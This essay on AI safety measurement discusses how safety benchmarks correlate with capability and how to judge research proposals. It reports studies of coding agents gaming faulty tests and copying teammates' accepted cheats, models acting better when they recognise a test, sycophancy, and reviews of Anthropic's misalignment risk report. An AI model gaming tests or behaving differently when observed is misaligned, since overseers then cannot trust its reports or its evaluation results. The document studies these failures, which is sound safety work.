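| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in research on overseeing advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in oversight research | 77.7% |
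| Chatbot Arena | Winning visitors' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues report that the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. That is a rather low figure to compare against, because an ability test should correlate more strongly with the combined score than with another single test. If the combined score captures 70.8% of the variation, a typical ability test correlates with it by about 84% (the square root of 0.708). The top five benchmarks in the table therefore look much like ordinary ability tests, while Chatbot Arena is less clear.

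How closely calibration tracked accuracy depended on the measure. Root-mean-square calibration error, a close relative of expected calibration error, had a correlation with accuracy of only 20.1% for language models and 15.2% for image models. For the Brier score, the correlations were 95.5% and 98.5%. A researcher who compares models' Brier scores is therefore mostly comparing their accuracy.

A clear warning from a benchmark's creators doesn't always prevent its misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions and a second set in which the text makes the answer clear. The second set is meant for comparison, and scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on it as a safety metric.

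The smaller correlations are uncertain because they come from only 26 chat models, many of them from the same families. A measured value of 33% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 60%. Safety work on a problem could still be useful even if the correlation is high, since a new method might raise a model's safety score without changing its capability. Safety researchers could correct for capability, just as Taori and colleagues' effective robustness corrects for accuracy.

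Ren and colleagues ask the creators of new safety benchmarks to report how strongly scores correlate with capability, and warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. This is a sensible amendment to the metric-first approach, and it helps identify problems that need dedicated work. For example, among the chat models they tested, the more capable ones tended to be more sycophantic, so waiting for better models would not have solved that problem.

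### Problems that were neglected in 2022

Hendrycks and Woodside also rated safety problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. They gave four alignment problems the highest rating for neglect: stopping models from gaining more power than they need, making them honest, getting them to act morally, and using them for research in moral philosophy. They thought a handful of people were working on limiting models' power and nobody was working on using them for moral philosophy. These ratings were two people's judgements and covered only problems suited to experiments, which excluded any that nobody knew how to test.

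They predicted that honesty would soon be less neglected because the idea was easy to sell to other researchers. By 2026, public benchmarks already measured many alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. An earlier benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, had measured power-seeking. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues combined three benchmarks of the kind of argument found in philosophy and in debates about the future of AI. They chose this subject because such work lacks practical feedback from experiments. Their index doesn't cover moral philosophy in particular, but it shows that researchers now try to score even this sort of reasoning.

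Research on honesty also shows how a field can accept the convenient part of a problem and leave the rest. A model is honest if it says what it believes, and truthful if what it says is correct. Hendrycks and Woodside chose honesty as the goal because work on truthfulness usually includes work on plain accuracy. Researchers nevertheless often used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, in experiments on truthfulness and deception. A wrong answer to one of these questions doesn't reveal whether the model was ignorant or lying, and scores largely rise with capability.

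A partial test is arguably a reasonable way to start work on a problem. Tiny changes to images were the convenient part of adversarial robustness, and studying them taught researchers to recognise bad defences. But those researchers knew the limits of their test, and several published complaints about it. A partial test does more harm when a company quotes the score as evidence about the whole problem.

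Experts in the older subjects can also identify neglected problems related to them. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) describes anomaly detection methods as mature, though none can guarantee to detect everything new. He says AI still needs ways to detect "counterfactual near misses". For example, a self-driving car may have a rule to stay two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, the car measures a gap of more than two metres and records no problem, although it would have broken the rule had the pedestrian stood still. Dietterich suggests using the mathematics of causation to work out what would have happened. This problem already has an exact definition, so it would be a good candidate for the metric-first approach.

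### Cheating that spreads between agents

Another newer problem, cheating by AI agents that work in teams, fits that approach closely. Companies increasingly use such teams, in which agents read and build on one another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies what happens when one agent cheats.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated. Software flagged suspicious code, and language models that weren't told which condition an agent had been in checked every flag. They rejected about a fifth of the flags in the first experiment, and Vaid then improved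 the software.

Vaid fixed the design and predictions for each of the 17 experiments in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

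Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. The timing of a warning mattered more. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already marked the cheat as accepted.

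In the first round of one team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions, a finding an engineer could act on immediately. The sentence said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With it, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

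The rates depended heavily on the setting. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when Vaid gave the networks a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

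Even so, other researchers can now compare models or safeguards on the same tasks, with agents working alone as a baseline. They will need to keep changing the tasks, because if a developer trained a model to spot impossible tests, its cheating rate would fall even though it might still copy other kinds of rule-breaking from its teammates.

### Can anyone measure the absence of misalignment?

It is much harder to show that a model is not misaligned, meaning that it has no harmful aims its developers failed to notice. The UK AISI, a government institute that tests advanced AI, calls working out how models behave when they have opportunities to cause harm "a significantly harder scientific problem". Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four models acting as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

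Testing language models poses a difficulty that testing image classifiers did not. A language model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual, so a clean result is ambiguous. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, 1,000 tests will reveal about five cases of misbehaviour, and its developers will estimate the rate at 0.5% instead of 5%. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

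Companies therefore combine tests with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

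METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They relied mainly on the models' limited capability, a reason that weakens as models become more capable, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

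The reviewers had limited access, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had more data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI might greatly accelerate research. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

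These reviews are useful criticism, but they don't produce a score that another laboratory could improve in small steps. Researchers can measure parts of the problem, such as how often a monitoring system catches misbehaviour they planted, but somebody still has to judge how strong the combined evidence is.

Safety engineers have long worked without a single benchmark. In the process Dietterich describes, they define where a system will operate, list the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and check that the design meets that limit. His example is a lorry on a motorway, with an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence through driving alone would take about 300 million hours without a death, or some 34,000 years for one lorry. Engineers therefore also count near misses, which are more common than deaths and can reveal a new kind of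 failure before anyone is hurt.

This process works poorly for a chatbot or a general-purpose agent. Dietterich points out that these systems usually have no defined area of operation, can cause a very wide range of harms, and change often. Counting near misses in real use may still be a practical complement to tests that a model could recognise as tests, provided companies record the near misses and let outsiders see the results.

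### Who has to be persuaded

Calibration researchers had to persuade conference reviewers, but someone who studies misalignment today may have more to gain from persuading a company. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists OpenAI papers on training models not to scheme and on how misalignment generalises, as well as Google DeepMind teams for oversight and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on its own blog and can act on a result without waiting for a conference to accept it.

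Companies and conferences may also value different subjects. Ren and colleagues say that scalable oversight, one of the problems in the 2016 agenda, attracted interest at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but little from the wider field. Companies also control access to unreleased models and internal records, so no university team could have done what METR did without Anthropic's cooperation.

Conference reviewers still matter. Vaid works at Harvard Business School and used models that outsiders can access, with problems from a peer-reviewed benchmark. A related study of cheating between agents appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2026, much as goal misgeneralisation had appeared at an ICML workshop in 2021. Academic researchers still need publications to get jobs. Most likely, reviewers influence which topics academics can build a career on, while companies decide which findings affect the most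 capable models.

Automation could weaken the reviewers' influence further. Chen and colleagues asked AI agents to reduce ten alignment failures, with public benchmarks as the target. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are "only proxies for real-world misalignment", and that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive further training. If the gains do last, anyone who builds a sound benchmark for a problem may be able to have agents work on it without first persuading other researchers to take an interest.

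### Judging a proposal without a score

People would still have to decide which problems and experiments deserve the effort. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well researchers and models make such choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question.

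When researchers compared two proposals for the same question, they agreed 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with people outside the pair was no better overall, at 49%, but it was 68% for judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident after the discussion. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

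For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these 92 choices. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. The standard error is about five percentage points, so even that score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Some models changed their preferences substantially when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

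The 77% applies to pairs chosen because the difference seemed clear, so it overstates how well experts agree about an ordinary pair. But the researchers had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals before the discussion, and might have agreed more with more time. TASTE is good evidence that experts struggle to judge safety proposals quickly. It has no comparison group of proposals for improving accuracy, so it can't show that safety proposals are harder to judge than other machine learning research.
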